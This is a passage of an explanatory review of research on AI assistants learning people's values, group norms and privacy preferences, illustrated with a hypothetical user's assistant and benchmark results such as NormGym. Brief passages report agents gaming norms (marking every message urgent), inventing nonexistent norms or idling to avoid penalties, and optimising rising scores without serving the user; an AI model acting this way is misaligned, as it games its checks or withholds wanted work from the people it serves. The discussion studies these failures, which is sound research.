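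Both papers tested the method on a consultation about energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. In spring 2020, 1,376 residents divided 100 points among six policies, such as leaving energy to the market or having the municipality take the lead. Of these residents, 876 also explained at least one choice, giving 3,229 written reasons. Four annotators labelled the values in these reasons, and the researchers used the five most frequent: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

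Two evaluators then read some participants' choices and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. They agreed on only 122 (45%) of the 269 comparisons they both judged. Liscio and colleagues report that the full method matched the evaluators' answer on those 122 comparisons 2.64 times as often as choices alone did. The figure was 3.31 in the earlier version of the paper.

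This improvement probably overstates what written reasons add. The starting table linked cost-effectiveness to all six policies, so ranking by choices alone put cost-effectiveness first, or tied for first, for every participant. A better table would have made the ranking by choices harder to beat. The evaluators had also read the same written reasons as the method, and ranking by reasons alone did almost as well as the full method. The study did not ask participants whether the rankings were right.

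The rule can also underrate values that people leave unstated. Leila didn't mention quality, so its score fell from 100 to 0, but she may have thought it too obvious to mention. An assistant that followed the new ranking might start buying bruised fruit to save €2.

### Choosing whom to question

When a participant's choices and reasons disagree, the agent could ask them about it, but with many participants it has to decide whom to ask first. Liscio and colleagues choose the people whose two value rankings, one from choices and one from reasons, are furthest apart. They measure this with the Kemeny distance, which adds 2 for each pair of values that the rankings put in opposite order and 1 for each pair tied in only one of them. In the food example, Leila's two rankings are 5 apart, out of a maximum of 6.

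The agent asks each selected person whether it has understood their reasons. It uses the answers to train a language model that recognises values in text, so one person's correction can also improve the rankings for other people. Liscio and colleagues simulated this step by using the annotators' existing labels instead of new answers. The model started with labels for 10% of the participants available for training and received labels for another 39 people in each round.

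They compared this strategy with choosing people at random and with choosing the texts where the model's predictions were least certain, and found no significant difference. With about 30% of the written reasons, all three strategies came close to the accuracy of a model trained on all the available data.

One likely problem is that the strategy tended to select people who had written little. When someone gives few reasons, most values tie in the ranking based on those reasons, and a ranking full of ties is far from almost any ranking based on choices. A large distance can therefore reflect missing information rather than inconsistency. Leila's assistant should check how many reasons she has given before suggesting that she contradicts herself.

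### Learning groundings, then weights

So far, the designer has had to specify how each value relates to the options. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that learns this too. The program first learns a grounding for each value, which is a way to score actions by that value, and then learns how much each value matters to a particular person.

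For the groundings, the program needs comparisons on one value at a time. For example, people might rate two ways of booking a trip for privacy. If one gets a 4 and the other a 2, a formula converts the ratings into a target of 0.88, where 0.5 would mean the two are equally private. A neural network scores each step and adds up the scores for each booking. Training adjusts the network until its comparisons match the targets as closely as possible. The size of each difference matters because the program will later have to weigh a large loss of privacy against a small saving.

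To learn one person's weights, the program keeps the groundings fixed and uses maximum-entropy IRL to find the weights that best reproduce how often she takes each action in each situation. This assumes that scores add up over the steps, that her overall judgment is a weighted sum with no negative weights, and that she chooses rationally by her values and considers anything else only to break ties.

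Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the program in two simulated settings. In one, firefighters balance professional practice against saving lives no matter what. In the other, drivers cross a road network modelled on part of Shanghai and care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The program learned the groundings from 10,000 comparisons per value for the firefighters and 7,000 for the drivers. With the correct weights, these groundings ranked over 98% of new pairs correctly for firefighters and all of them for drivers.

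The program also recovered the firefighters' weights almost perfectly. For the drivers, it sometimes got the weights wrong but still predicted their behaviour well. One simulated driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67. The program estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45, yet ranked 95% of new pairs of routes correctly. Driving on fast roads in this network also tends to use less fuel, so a driver who cares only about time can look like one who cares about the environment. The mistake would matter on a road where driving fast used more fuel. Leila's assistant could make a similar mistake if the shops that collect the least data were also the nearest.

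These tests were easier than real life in two ways. The simulated people fit the program's assumptions by design, including the assumption of rationality, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed behaviour alone can't justify. In the second stage, the program also had each person's complete policy, whereas a real assistant would see only a limited number of choices.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) describes a related algorithm that learns from many people at once. Each simulated person says which of two sequences of actions she prefers overall and which is better by each value, but not by how much. The algorithm looks for one shared grounding that fits as many of the answers about single values as possible. It then sorts people into groups with similar priorities and finds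 weights for each group, aiming to predict the members' overall preferences while keeping the groups distinct.

In a version of the firefighter setting with 15 simulated people, it predicted 96.8% of overall preferences in new comparisons, compared with 92.2% for an existing algorithm. In a driving simulation with 28 people, it predicted 90.8%, compared with 89.0%. It learned some values less well than others. In the driving simulation, its grounding of comfort agreed with only about 75% of people's answers. It also sometimes found two groups whose different weights led to the same behaviour.

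Of these methods, only an earlier one, from *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), has been tested on real data, and that test covered single choices, not sequences. All of the methods assume that people largely agree on what each value means. That may be reasonable for doctors discussing patient autonomy, but it fails in Leila's home. To Leila, privacy mostly means keeping data from companies, while to Nora it means that her parents can't see what she orders. A shared definition, or grounding, of privacy would misrepresent at least one of them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave separate groundings for each person to future work.

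## Learning norms from instruction, observation and sanctions

Leila has the final say on whether her assistant has learned her tastes correctly, but she can be mistaken about a norm because it belongs to a group. Suppose she works in the reading room of her local library, and the assistant has to decide whether to put phone calls through to her there. Even if she enjoys a chat, the assistant needs to know whether people in that room expect each other not to take calls.

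Many norms are also arbitrary. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reading the Room* that groups vigorously enforce dress codes and greeting rituals that do nothing for anyone's material welfare. Researchers call these "silly rules". An assistant could guess some of Leila's purchases from her values, but it couldn't infer from anyone's values that the regulars always leave the window table free. Such norms vary between groups and can change quickly, so a language model can't rely on having learned them in training.

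A norm is easiest to see when somebody breaks it. Nobody minds if Leila drinks tea instead of coffee, but people may turn to look if she answers her phone. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) defines norms by conventional patterns of sanctioning within a community. It also describes sanctions as signals to bystanders, who can learn what is acceptable by seeing someone else glared at. These signals are often vague, however. Wynn and colleagues note that people tend to punish breaches with silence, avoidance or exclusion, and rarely explain which rule the person broke.

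### Four sources of evidence

| Source | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The rule itself, with its conditions and exceptions | The speaker may forget exceptions or describe a rule nobody follows |
| Other people's compliance | What people usually do | They might have done the same without a norm |
| A penalty for someone else | The group objects to something about that act | It may be unclear what, and the agent has to wait for a breach |
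| A penalty for the agent | The group objects to something the agent just did | It may be unclear what, and Leila may already have lost goodwill |

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes two contrasting traditions. In one, designers state norms in deontic logic, which classifies actions as obligatory, permitted or forbidden. A program can then check its own conduct and deduce duties that nobody stated. This approach is transparent but works poorly in large, uncertain environments. In the other, an agent learns by trial and error and receives a penalty for each forbidden action. This works better in complex environments, but nobody can be sure what the agent has learned.

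Alcaraz combines the two by having a learning agent answer to advisers that argue about whether a norm applies. The advisers consider reasons that cancel a norm and reasons that restore it. For example, the reading room's quiet rule might lapse during the Saturday children's hour, but still apply during that hour in exam season. Alcaraz also warns of "norm avoidance", in which an agent learns to game the norms. If urgent messages were exempt from the rule against writing to colleagues after eight, an assistant might start marking every message as urgent.

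### Prohibitions and obligations as rules

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) also combines written rules with learning, but its agents learn by watching others. The model has two types of norm. Each is a function that takes everything an agent has done so far and returns 0 if the agent complied or 1 if it broke the norm.

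A prohibition consists of a set of actions and a forbidden result. An agent breaks it by taking one of those actions and causing that result. In one simulated world, for example, an agent may not move onto a square that has apples on it and lies in someone else's territory.

An obligation consists of a condition, a required result and a deadline. For example, when the river is more than 30% polluted, an agent with the role of cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. Leila's office might expect an answer to every client by the end of the day. Obligations are harder to learn by watching, because the condition may seldom arise and a message that is unanswered at noon could still be answered on time.

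The agent learns as follows:

1. It starts with a list of candidate norms and gives each a low prior probability.
2. For each candidate, it predicts what the others would do if they were pursuing their own goals and also following that norm.
3. It watches what they actually do.
4. It updates the probability of each norm using Bayes' rule.

Step 2 uses the same kind of formula as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Breaking a norm reduces an action's value, so breaches should be rare but possible.

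The model also assumes that everyone follows the same norms and acts as if they knew them for certain. The agent can therefore pool evidence from everyone it watches, and it doesn't have to guess what each of them believes about the norms. Finally, the agent updates its belief in each candidate norm separately, as if no other norm existed. Otherwise it would have to consider every combination of norms, and the 68 candidates in the main experiment can be combined in about 3 × 10²⁰ ways.

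### A worked example: calls in the reading room

Suppose the assistant initially assigns a probability of 0.2 to calls being banned in the reading room. Each time someone's phone buzzes, the assistant notes whether that person takes the call at their desk. It assumes that people would take 40% of these calls at their desks if there were no ban, and 5% if there were one.

The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the probability that there is a ban divided by the probability that there isn't. The prior odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. A quiet occasion has a probability of 0.95 with a ban and 0.60 without one, so each one multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.58. After five quiet occasions, the odds are 0.25 × 1.58⁵, or about 2.5, so the probability of a ban is about 0.71.

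Then a man takes a call, and nobody reacts. A call is one-eighth as likely with a ban as without one, so the odds of a ban fall to about 0.31 and the probability to about 0.24, almost cancelling out the effect of the five quiet occasions.

That update uses only the call, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's model would, because their agents learn from actions and not from sanctions. An assistant could also learn from people's reactions. Suppose it expects someone to glare at 60% of calls if there is a ban, but at only 2% if there isn't. If someone glares at the man, the probability of a ban rises from 0.71 to 0.90. If nobody reacts, it falls to 0.11. The same call can be evidence for or against a ban, depending on how people respond.

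Quiet occasions are informative in this example only because people would take many calls if there were no norm. Leila's colleagues might write after eight on only 5% of evenings if there were no norm against it, and on 1% if there were one. Starting again from a probability of 0.2 that the norm exists, the assistant would need about 56 evenings without a message to reach 0.71. It would learn much faster from seeing a single late message and the reply.

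The assistant also has to decide how to act on a probability. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan try two methods. With a threshold, an agent follows every norm whose probability is high enough. If the probability of a ban is 0.71, the assistant would hold Leila's calls with a threshold of 0.5, but put them through with a threshold of 0.95, the level at which Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan count a norm as learned. With sampling, an agent randomly draws a set of norms to follow for a while, so the assistant would act as if there were a ban about 71% of the time. Sampling lets an agent test uncertain norms. But in a library, people would glare at Leila if her assistant broke a norm, so the choice should also depend on how serious a breach would be.

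### What the simulated agents learned

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested the model in a simulated world where agents collect apples, which regrow more slowly as a river gets dirtier. In the main experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed five norms. It learned most of these norms within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learned from rewards and penalties had needed millions. The comparison somewhat favors the newcomer, because it started with a list of possible norms that included the correct ones.

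The newcomer learned one obligation poorly. Farmers had to pay their cleaner in apples, but to do so they had to chase the cleaner, and they often failed. After 300 steps, the newcomer gave this norm an average probability of only 0.4, because it had treated failure to comply as evidence that there was no norm. An assistant could make the same mistake in an office where everyone is supposed to answer clients the same day but few people have time to.

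By the end, the newcomer had learned 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. For example, it inferred that agents may not move when the river is more than 55% polluted. Nobody had moved in those conditions, but only because the cleaner never let the river get that dirty. The newcomer also accepted overlapping versions of the same norm, such as one for 30% pollution and one for 40%, because it evaluated each candidate separately.

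False norms make an assistant less useful. If it avoids one real offence but also obeys two bans that don't exist, it will often fail to do things Leila wants, and she may never find out why.

In another experiment, agents died and newcomers replaced them. The community preserved a ban on eating too many apples even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but it lost its obligations even when they lived for 600. Each obligation applied to only one role, so a newcomer had few agents to learn it from. Every ten steps, the agents also drew a new set of norms to follow, so they often abandoned an obligation halfway through. When three agents started out with no norms, they came to believe in the same ones, many of them silly rules. These agents had a built-in motive to comply with whatever norms they believed in, which helps useless norms persist.

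### NormGym: hidden norms and visible penalties

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether current AI agents can learn unfamiliar norms from a community's behaviour and sanctions. The agent enters a simulated place such as a café, where it has to reach the counter or a seat and then leave, while five to nine other agents pursue their own goals. One hidden norm applies to everyone, and anyone who breaks it gets a red X for one step.

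The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, so that a model can't rely on what it already knows about manners. They fall into four families:

- **Access** (12 norms) concerns where agents may go. For example, everyone must leave by the left door.
- **Procedure** (11 norms) concerns how or when they may move, such as only on even-numbered turns.
- **Coordination** (16 norms) concerns the shape of the queue at the counter, which may have to zigzag.
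- **Allocation** (11 norms) concerns who may use what. Agents in orange shirts might have to sit in the top left.

The agent spends 200 steps in the café, updating a written description of what it thinks the norm is. It then keeps its final description for three new runs in the café and three in a place it hasn't seen. Li and colleagues designed these runs so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. The main measure is joint success, which requires the agent to reach both goals without ever breaking the norm.

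| Participant | Joint success in the café |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% |
| Best human performance on each norm | 88.0% |

The tasks were easy, as Claude Opus 5 reached 95.7% of its goals. GPT-5.6 Sol could usually follow a norm once it knew it, so most of its failures came from not working out the norm. In unfamiliar places, Claude Opus 5 still achieved 51.3%.

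Fifty people tried two norms each, from a random half of the set, and Li and colleagues based the human figure on the best performance on each norm. The figure therefore shows that people can solve most of the tasks, but a typical person might do worse.

### Learning from other people's mistakes

The models' descriptions of the norm improved most after their own breaches, less after other agents' breaches and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol described the norm as a ban on moving within six squares of an agent from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty, but the model kept this description until it was penalized itself. Even if only one breach in ten drew a penalty, the chance of 173 breaches in a row going unpunished would be about 1 in 80 million.

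Most of the human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or equally on others' experiences and their own. An assistant that learns only from its own penalties would have to annoy each of Leila's colleagues to learn their norms.

More experience didn't fix this. The stronger models' descriptions improved quickly during the first 50 steps, then levelled off while the models continued to break norms. Like Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer, the models also invented norms. Invented norms made up 43% of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final descriptions. In one case, the model correctly worked out how the queue should bend but also invented a rule that agents had to keep away from the doorways.

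Li and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Training worked best when it combined choosing a permitted action with judging whether another agent's move broke the norm. On the 17 test norms, the model's accuracy at judging moves rose from 53.4% to 83.6%. But its joint success in the full test rose only from 0% to 13.7%, or seven runs out of 51, and it still barely revised its beliefs after watching others. Larger models might benefit more from such training.

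Penalties alone were even less effective. Li and colleagues trained simpler programs by trial and error, for a million steps per norm. Without penalties, these programs completed nearly every task in the café but usually broke the norm. With penalties, they completed only 11% to 16% of their goals and achieved joint success in 8% to 13% of runs. They spent more than half their steps waiting, and in about a fifth of runs they did nothing else. If Leila's assistant were trained mainly on complaints, it might likewise learn to avoid them by not sending messages.

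Learning norms in a real office would be harder in some ways than in NormGym, where there is one fixed norm, the other agents follow a script, and every breach gets an immediate, unmistakable mark. In an office, Piet might say nothing about a late message and just be a little less friendly on Monday. But most office norms are less arbitrary than a zigzag queue, so a language model could start with better guesses.

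### Norms and personal habits

Wynn and colleagues tested agents with a much vaguer sanction. In their experiment, a newcomer and two established agents discuss difficult exam questions. The established agents share their reasoning only if the newcomer follows a hidden norm, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". Otherwise they reply "No response."

A record of its last ten discussions was not enough for the newcomer, even when it ran on a leading model such as Claude Sonnet. It did much better when a separate component worked out the norm and edited the newcomer's messages, but success varied widely with the type of norm and the model.

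The researchers then gave individual agents habits that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these too, and those that followed the real norm best also tended to copy the most habits. In one case, the norm was to include a particular symbol, but the component's description of the norm also required a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish", which were other agents' habits.

Children also copy pointless actions, often because they take them to be norms, but they copy less when copying has a downside. To see whether the models would also become more selective, Wynn and colleagues limited answers to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Most of the models didn't. The best model's accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half.

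NormGym gives a more favourable result. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit. The model still scored 100% on six of them. This test used a stronger model, clearer penalties and only norms the model had already mastered, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Together they suggest that an assistant is most likely to mistake habits, such as how a colleague signs emails, for norms when people's disapproval is hard to read.

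One remedy is to look for people who don't share the habit and see how others treat them. If Leila's other colleagues sign off with just their names and still get friendly answers, the haiku is Piet's own taste.

### Telling an agent the norm

Instruction avoids much of this guesswork. GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success in NormGym more than doubled when it was told the norm, and *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, February 2026) found a similar effect. It tested requests that make sense only to someone who knows the relevant norm. If a person asks a robot for "a mug" and there is one clean mug and two dirty ones, the robot should bring the clean one if she wants a drink, but she probably means a dirty one if she is washing up.

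Abrams and colleagues showed 210 people short written scenes like this one. They kept the 51 in which the object that fitted the norm won or tied the vote, and used software to generate 9,000 variations. Given only a description of the scene, twelve language models chose the expected object 44.2% of the time on average. A more formal description made almost no difference. When the prompt also listed the norms, the average rose to 70.5%, and GPT-4.1's score rose from 59.6% to 99.6%.

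The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may need less help. The expected answers are also debatable. Even in the scenes that Abrams and colleagues kept, 31% to 65% of people, depending on the norm, chose only the expected object, and many others chose it along with something else. Some model answers that differed from the answer key may therefore have been reasonable interpretations.

Leila's assistant faces the same problem with files. If she asks it to "send the school the photo from Saturday" and there are three, it should probably avoid the two that show other people's children. It could infer that, but it would be more reliable if she had told it the norm.

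Conversation is a natural way to give such instructions. *Sketching Robot Programs On the Fly* (2023) describes systems that let people use dialogue to program robots to navigate, assemble things or interact socially. In one, a person teaches the robot a new task by giving instructions while it works, and later research showed that the robot could apply what it had learned in other situations. Some researchers expect household robots to learn the rules of their surroundings this way too. Most of this work is about teaching tasks, and norms need more detail. "Don't call people during dinner" doesn't specify whose dinner, which calls or what to do in an emergency. An assistant given this rule should ask about these details, ideally using the kind of edge cases that work well in interviews about values.

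Both tests gave the models an accurate statement of the norm, but Leila can't provide one for most of her office's norms. The assistant would do better to treat what she tells it as a strong prior. If she says nobody writes after eight and the assistant then sees four colleagues chatting happily at nine, it should ask her about it.

### Predicting privacy rules from similar users

An agent could also borrow rules from people who resemble its user. Serramia, Seymour and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Privacy Preferences for Smart Devices as Norms*, do this for devices such as smart speakers. They argue that people who face constant questions about their data often just click "yes". They predict one person's preference and call it a norm because every app and device in that person's home then has to obey it, though people outside the home don't have to share it.

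Suppose the assistant doesn't know whether Leila would let a recipe app see the family's shopping list. It finds the users whose known answers are closest to hers and averages their views on this question, scored from −1 for total disapproval to 1 for total approval. If five similar users gave −1, −1, −0.5, −0.5 and 0, the average is −0.6. With fixed thresholds of −0.25 and 0.25, the assistant would forbid sharing because the average is below the lower threshold.

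Serramia and colleagues also propose thresholds that depend on confidence, which is lower when the similar users disagree. Here the confidence is about 0.6, which moves the threshold for a ban to about −0.8, so the assistant would set no rule and could ask Leila instead. At full confidence, their formula sets the threshold for permitting sharing at 0.33 and the threshold for forbidding it at −0.67, so forbidding requires stronger evidence than permitting. The reverse would make more sense for Leila.

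They tested the predictions on a survey of 1,737 people, who rated how acceptable it was to share various kinds of data on a scale from 1 to 5. The predictions were off by an average of 0.60 points, compared with 1.04 when the average answer of all participants was used as the prediction and 1.61 for random guesses. For the 100 people whose answers varied most, the error was 0.75. In a follow-up, 47 people rated the predicted rules as more appropriate than random ones, but the predicted rules' rating was only about a quarter of the way from the random rules' rating to a perfect one.

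*CIDER* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to make similar predictions from a person's own history. In the study, 169 people saw situations in which sharing information would break a privacy norm, such as a coach telling a friend about an athlete's medical problem. For each situation, they judged nine versions of the message that varied in how detailed they were and how easily someone could identify the person described. Participants accepted about half of the versions overall, ranging from 74% of the vaguest, anonymous versions to 29% of the most detailed versions with names. Knowing that a norm forbids a disclosure therefore isn't enough to predict whether a particular person will object to it.

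GPT-5.4 predicted 61.9% of people's answers correctly without seeing any of their earlier answers, and 72.5% when given their answers to six earlier situations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 60.6% to 72.0%. Some of the remaining errors came from putting general norms ahead of the person's own earlier answers. In the coach's case, GPT-5.4 predicted that one participant would reject every version because coaches have a duty of confidentiality, but that participant had accepted all nine.

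Small models that could run on Leila's own devices did worse, and Llama 3.1 8B never got above 59.7%. To get the better predictions, she would probably have to send her history of privacy decisions to an AI company, the kind of disclosure she wants her assistant to prevent.

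## Checking whether the answers can be relied on

Changes of mind hurt active learning more than anything else in the simulations, so it matters how often real people give an answer they wouldn't repeat. To check Leila's answers, her assistant can ask again, predict choices it hasn't used, test whether its model has the right form, read its conclusions back to her, and compare them with what she does, roughly in that order.

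### Asking again

Response stability is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Most surveys can't measure it because they ask each question once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured it by asking people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and invited them to ten sessions of 60 pairs each over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, reshuffled so that people were less likely to recognise them. The results cover the people who answered at least half the questions, 19 of the 30 and 52 of the 82.

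When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, individuals gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On controversial pairs, they gave a different answer about 10–18% of the time according to the paper's summary, though the averages for single pairs range only from 10% to 14%. Some people never changed their answer, while others split their answers evenly. Only 5 of the 52 people were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

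Carelessness doesn't explain this well. In the larger study, people had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Answers that went against a person's usual choice also took longer, with a median of 8 seconds compared with 6.

Close calls explain more of the instability. Boerstler and colleagues estimated each person's weights, used them to score both patients, and found that people were less stable when the scores were close (a correlation of 0.43 between the gap and stability). Part of that link is automatic, because the weights were estimated partly from the repeated answers, and inconsistent answers pull the two scores together. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, avoided this problem by estimating weights from the other pairs, and still found the link. Their 404 participants changed their answers 6–20% of the time,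 depending on the pair. Another 1,006 people had dropped out or failed attention checks, so people in general may be less consistent than these figures suggest.

Someone who gives her usual answer 85% of the time will contradict herself on about a quarter of the questions she is asked twice, because either answer could be the unusual one (2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255). So if Leila contradicts herself on a quarter of the repeated questions, the assistant should assume that about 15% of her answers, not 25%, are the opposite of her usual ones.

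### What reversed answers do to an estimate

In the hotel example, Leila's choice of the more private site X raised the probability of the privacy hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.83. If 15% of her answers are reversed at random, she will say X with probability 0.85 × 0.83 + 0.15 × 0.17 = 0.73 under the privacy hypothesis and 0.27 under the cost hypothesis. Because the two hypotheses were equally likely at the start, one answer of X now raises the probability of the privacy hypothesis to only 0.73.

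The assistant can recover some of the loss by asking Leila again on another day, which can correct for random reversals. It can't correct for the 17% chance the logistic rule already gave her of choosing against her weights, if that chance reflects something lasting about the two sites that the scores leave out, such as better cancellation terms. On that assumption, the probability of hearing X twice is 0.83 × 0.85² + 0.17 × 0.15², or about 0.60, under the privacy hypothesis and about 0.14 under the cost hypothesis. The posterior probability of the privacy hypothesis is therefore 0.60 / 0.74, or 0.81.

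| Leila's answers, with 15% reversed | Probability of the privacy hypothesis |
|---|---|
| X once | 0.73 |
| X twice to the same question | 0.81 |
| X three times to the same question | 0.83 |
| X, then Y, to the same question | 0.50 |
| The private site in two different pairs with the same scores | 0.88 |

The assistant can't get past 0.83, the value of one perfectly reliable answer, no matter how often it repeats the question. It learns more by asking about a new pair of sites, because whatever was peculiar about the first pair probably won't apply to the second. Repeats are therefore most useful for finding out how stable Leila's answers are. They also need to be spaced out, because if the assistant asks again ten minutes later, she will remember what she said.

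Random reversals are less harmful than real ones, which cluster in close calls, the answers that show where a person switches from one option to the other. *Aligning to Illusions* compared reversals of close and clear calls using reward models, programs that learn from people's comparisons to score AI responses. Reversing the closest 30% of comparisons changed 40% of the smaller model's preferences, while reversing the 30% with the clearest winners changed 23%. Reversing half of all comparisons at random changed only slightly more than 40%.

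### Predicting choices the model hasn't seen

The assistant can set aside some of Leila's answers, fit its model to the rest, and see how many of the set-aside answers it predicts correctly. To judge the result, it needs to know how well it would do by assuming she is an average customer. It also needs to know how consistently she answers the same question, since a model that always predicts her usual answer can't be right more often than she gives it.

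An assistant should test its model of a person on answers given later than the ones used to train it. Keswani and colleagues trained models on one session and tested them on later sessions. For people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable, errors increased with the number of questions since training in three of four tests. When the test answers came from all sessions, the error rate for these people was 16 percentage points higher than for stable people. An assistant that tested its model on random answers from the same week as the training answers could miss that the model was going out of date.

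Accuracy also falls only slightly when a small share of the training data is wrong. In *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly reversing 10% of the comparisons used to train a reward model lowered its accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. When 50% were reversed, the data held no information about what people preferred, and choosing the response the model scored highest was no better than choosing at random. The scores of the chosen responses still rose as the number of responses to choose from increased, so an assistant shouldn't take its own rising scores as a sign that it is serving Leila better.

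Boerstler and colleagues' models predicted about 90% of a person's choices. But when they trained separate models on different sessions of the same person, the models agreed on only about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, compared with 73–75% for models of different people. These figures make people look more inconsistent than they are, because one session has too few answers to determine a model precisely. Boerstler and colleagues also simulated people who followed one fixed rule perfectly, and the models of their separate sessions agreed on only 88% of pairs. More than half of the apparent inconsistency would therefore have appeared even if nobody had changed their mind.

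### Testing the model's form

A model can predict well and still misdescribe how a person decides. A weighted sum is additive, which means that each feature contributes its own amount whatever the other features are. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney and why. Many said that giving each feature a weight came closest to what they did, although they couldn't supply exact weights. Their explanations often described something else:

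- Ten of them used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature. Some, for example, only considered whether a patient had any dependents, not how many.
- Some counted a patient's children only if the children were young.
- Several dropped small differences. One ignored two extra years on the waiting list and decided by the years of life each patient would gain.

An additive model can represent a threshold, because the designer can score dependents as 0 for none and 1 for any, then add up the scores as before. It can't represent a rule that counts children only when they are young, because the weight on children then depends on another feature. A rule that ignores small differences in waiting time is harder still, because whether waiting time matters then depends on the other patient, and no score for one patient alone can capture that.

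Four of the 20 also changed their minds during the interview about whether a feature mattered, and six were unsure of their judgments. A model that fits one fixed set of weights would not show these changes or this uncertainty.

A model may predict people's choices accurately even if it misrepresents how they decide. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) fitted many kinds of model to choices from Boerstler and colleagues' two studies. A standard weighted sum predicted 90% of held-out choices in one study and 89% in the other. Their own model, which can learn thresholds and let one feature change the effect of another, predicted 90% in both. In that model's fit to one participant, having any dependents mattered far more than how many, and extra years of life counted only for patients with no dependents. The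 weighted sum captured neither pattern, but its accuracy for that participant was just two percentage points lower.

A better test is to ask questions for which the forms predict different answers. Suppose the assistant's weighted sum implies that keeping the family's address from one company is worth €5 to Leila. The assistant can ask whether she would pay €4 to reduce the number of companies that have the address from one to none, and whether she would pay €4 to reduce it from six to five. The weighted sum predicts that she would pay both times. If she would pay only to get to none, she probably cares whether any company has the address, not how many do. Asking the same questions about a parcel for Nora would show whether the answers depend on whose data it is. This test can only rule out forms that somebody has thought of.

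### Reading the result back

When the assistant tells Leila what it has concluded, a correction from her is much better evidence of her views than her agreement, because people often endorse answers they never gave. In the swapped-choice experiment in *Aligning to Illusions*, participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps. The swaps were easy to miss because participants had judged unfamiliar AI responses and couldn't see the two texts side by side.

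People notice more when the opinion is their own, but not reliably. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements, then used a hidden slip of paper to reverse the meaning of two. People accepted just over half of the reversed statements as their own view, and many argued for them. 69% of participants missed at least one reversal. People with more extreme ratings were more likely to notice, but participants still failed to correct 31% of the ratings at the very end of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral opinions were no more likely to notice than the rest.

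Suppose the assistant's summaries are right 80% of the time, and Leila approves every correct one. If she also approves 53% of the wrong ones, as in the park, her approval raises the probability that a summary is right to 88%. If she approves 91% of the wrong ones, the probability rises only to 81%. For the same reason, the high approval ratings for the moral graph are weak evidence.

Objections can mislead too. Keswani and colleagues asked the participants who finished all five sessions which features had influenced them. The most consistent people tended to list more features than their choices depended on, though the difference between groups was borderline. Someone like that might reject an accurate summary because it seemed too simple.

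### Comparing answers with real conduct

None of the kidney participants had anything at stake, and Boerstler and colleagues note that doctors or patients might answer differently. Psychologists have long been troubled by the gap between what people say and what they do, and many economists dismiss stated preferences in favour of what people buy. Leila's assistant can check for a gap by recording a prediction before each purchase and comparing it with what she chooses.

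Suppose Leila says she would pay €20 more to keep her phone number off a hotel site, but on four of her next five trips she books through the cheaper site, which requires it. Her answer may have been wishful, or the site may have required the number only on the last page, when starting again would have taken her ten minutes. The assistant can find out by showing what each site requires next to its price. If she now pays the €20, her answer was right and she made the earlier bookings to avoid starting again. If she still takes the cheaper site, the assistant should give privacy less weight when booking hotels. It should leave out any booking where it showed her only one offer, because she had nothing to choose between.

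### Why an answer changes

An unstable answer could be noise, a real change of mind, a preference constructed on the spot, or a sign that the person has no settled view. The idea that people construct preferences comes from decades of experiments. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic considers three possibilities. People might know their preferences as they know the multiplication table, report them with some error as they do their body temperature, or have none until they are asked. Slovic argues that the evidence fits the last possibility best, because people often work out a preference while answering.

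In a study at a Las Vegas casino, players compared two bets. With the safer bet, they had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24. With the long shot, they had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. Both bets were worth 9 chips on average, and players chose them about equally often. But when players had to name a selling price for each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet asked more for the long shot. Slovic attributes this to people paying more attention to the amount they could win when they name a price, and to the odds when they choose.

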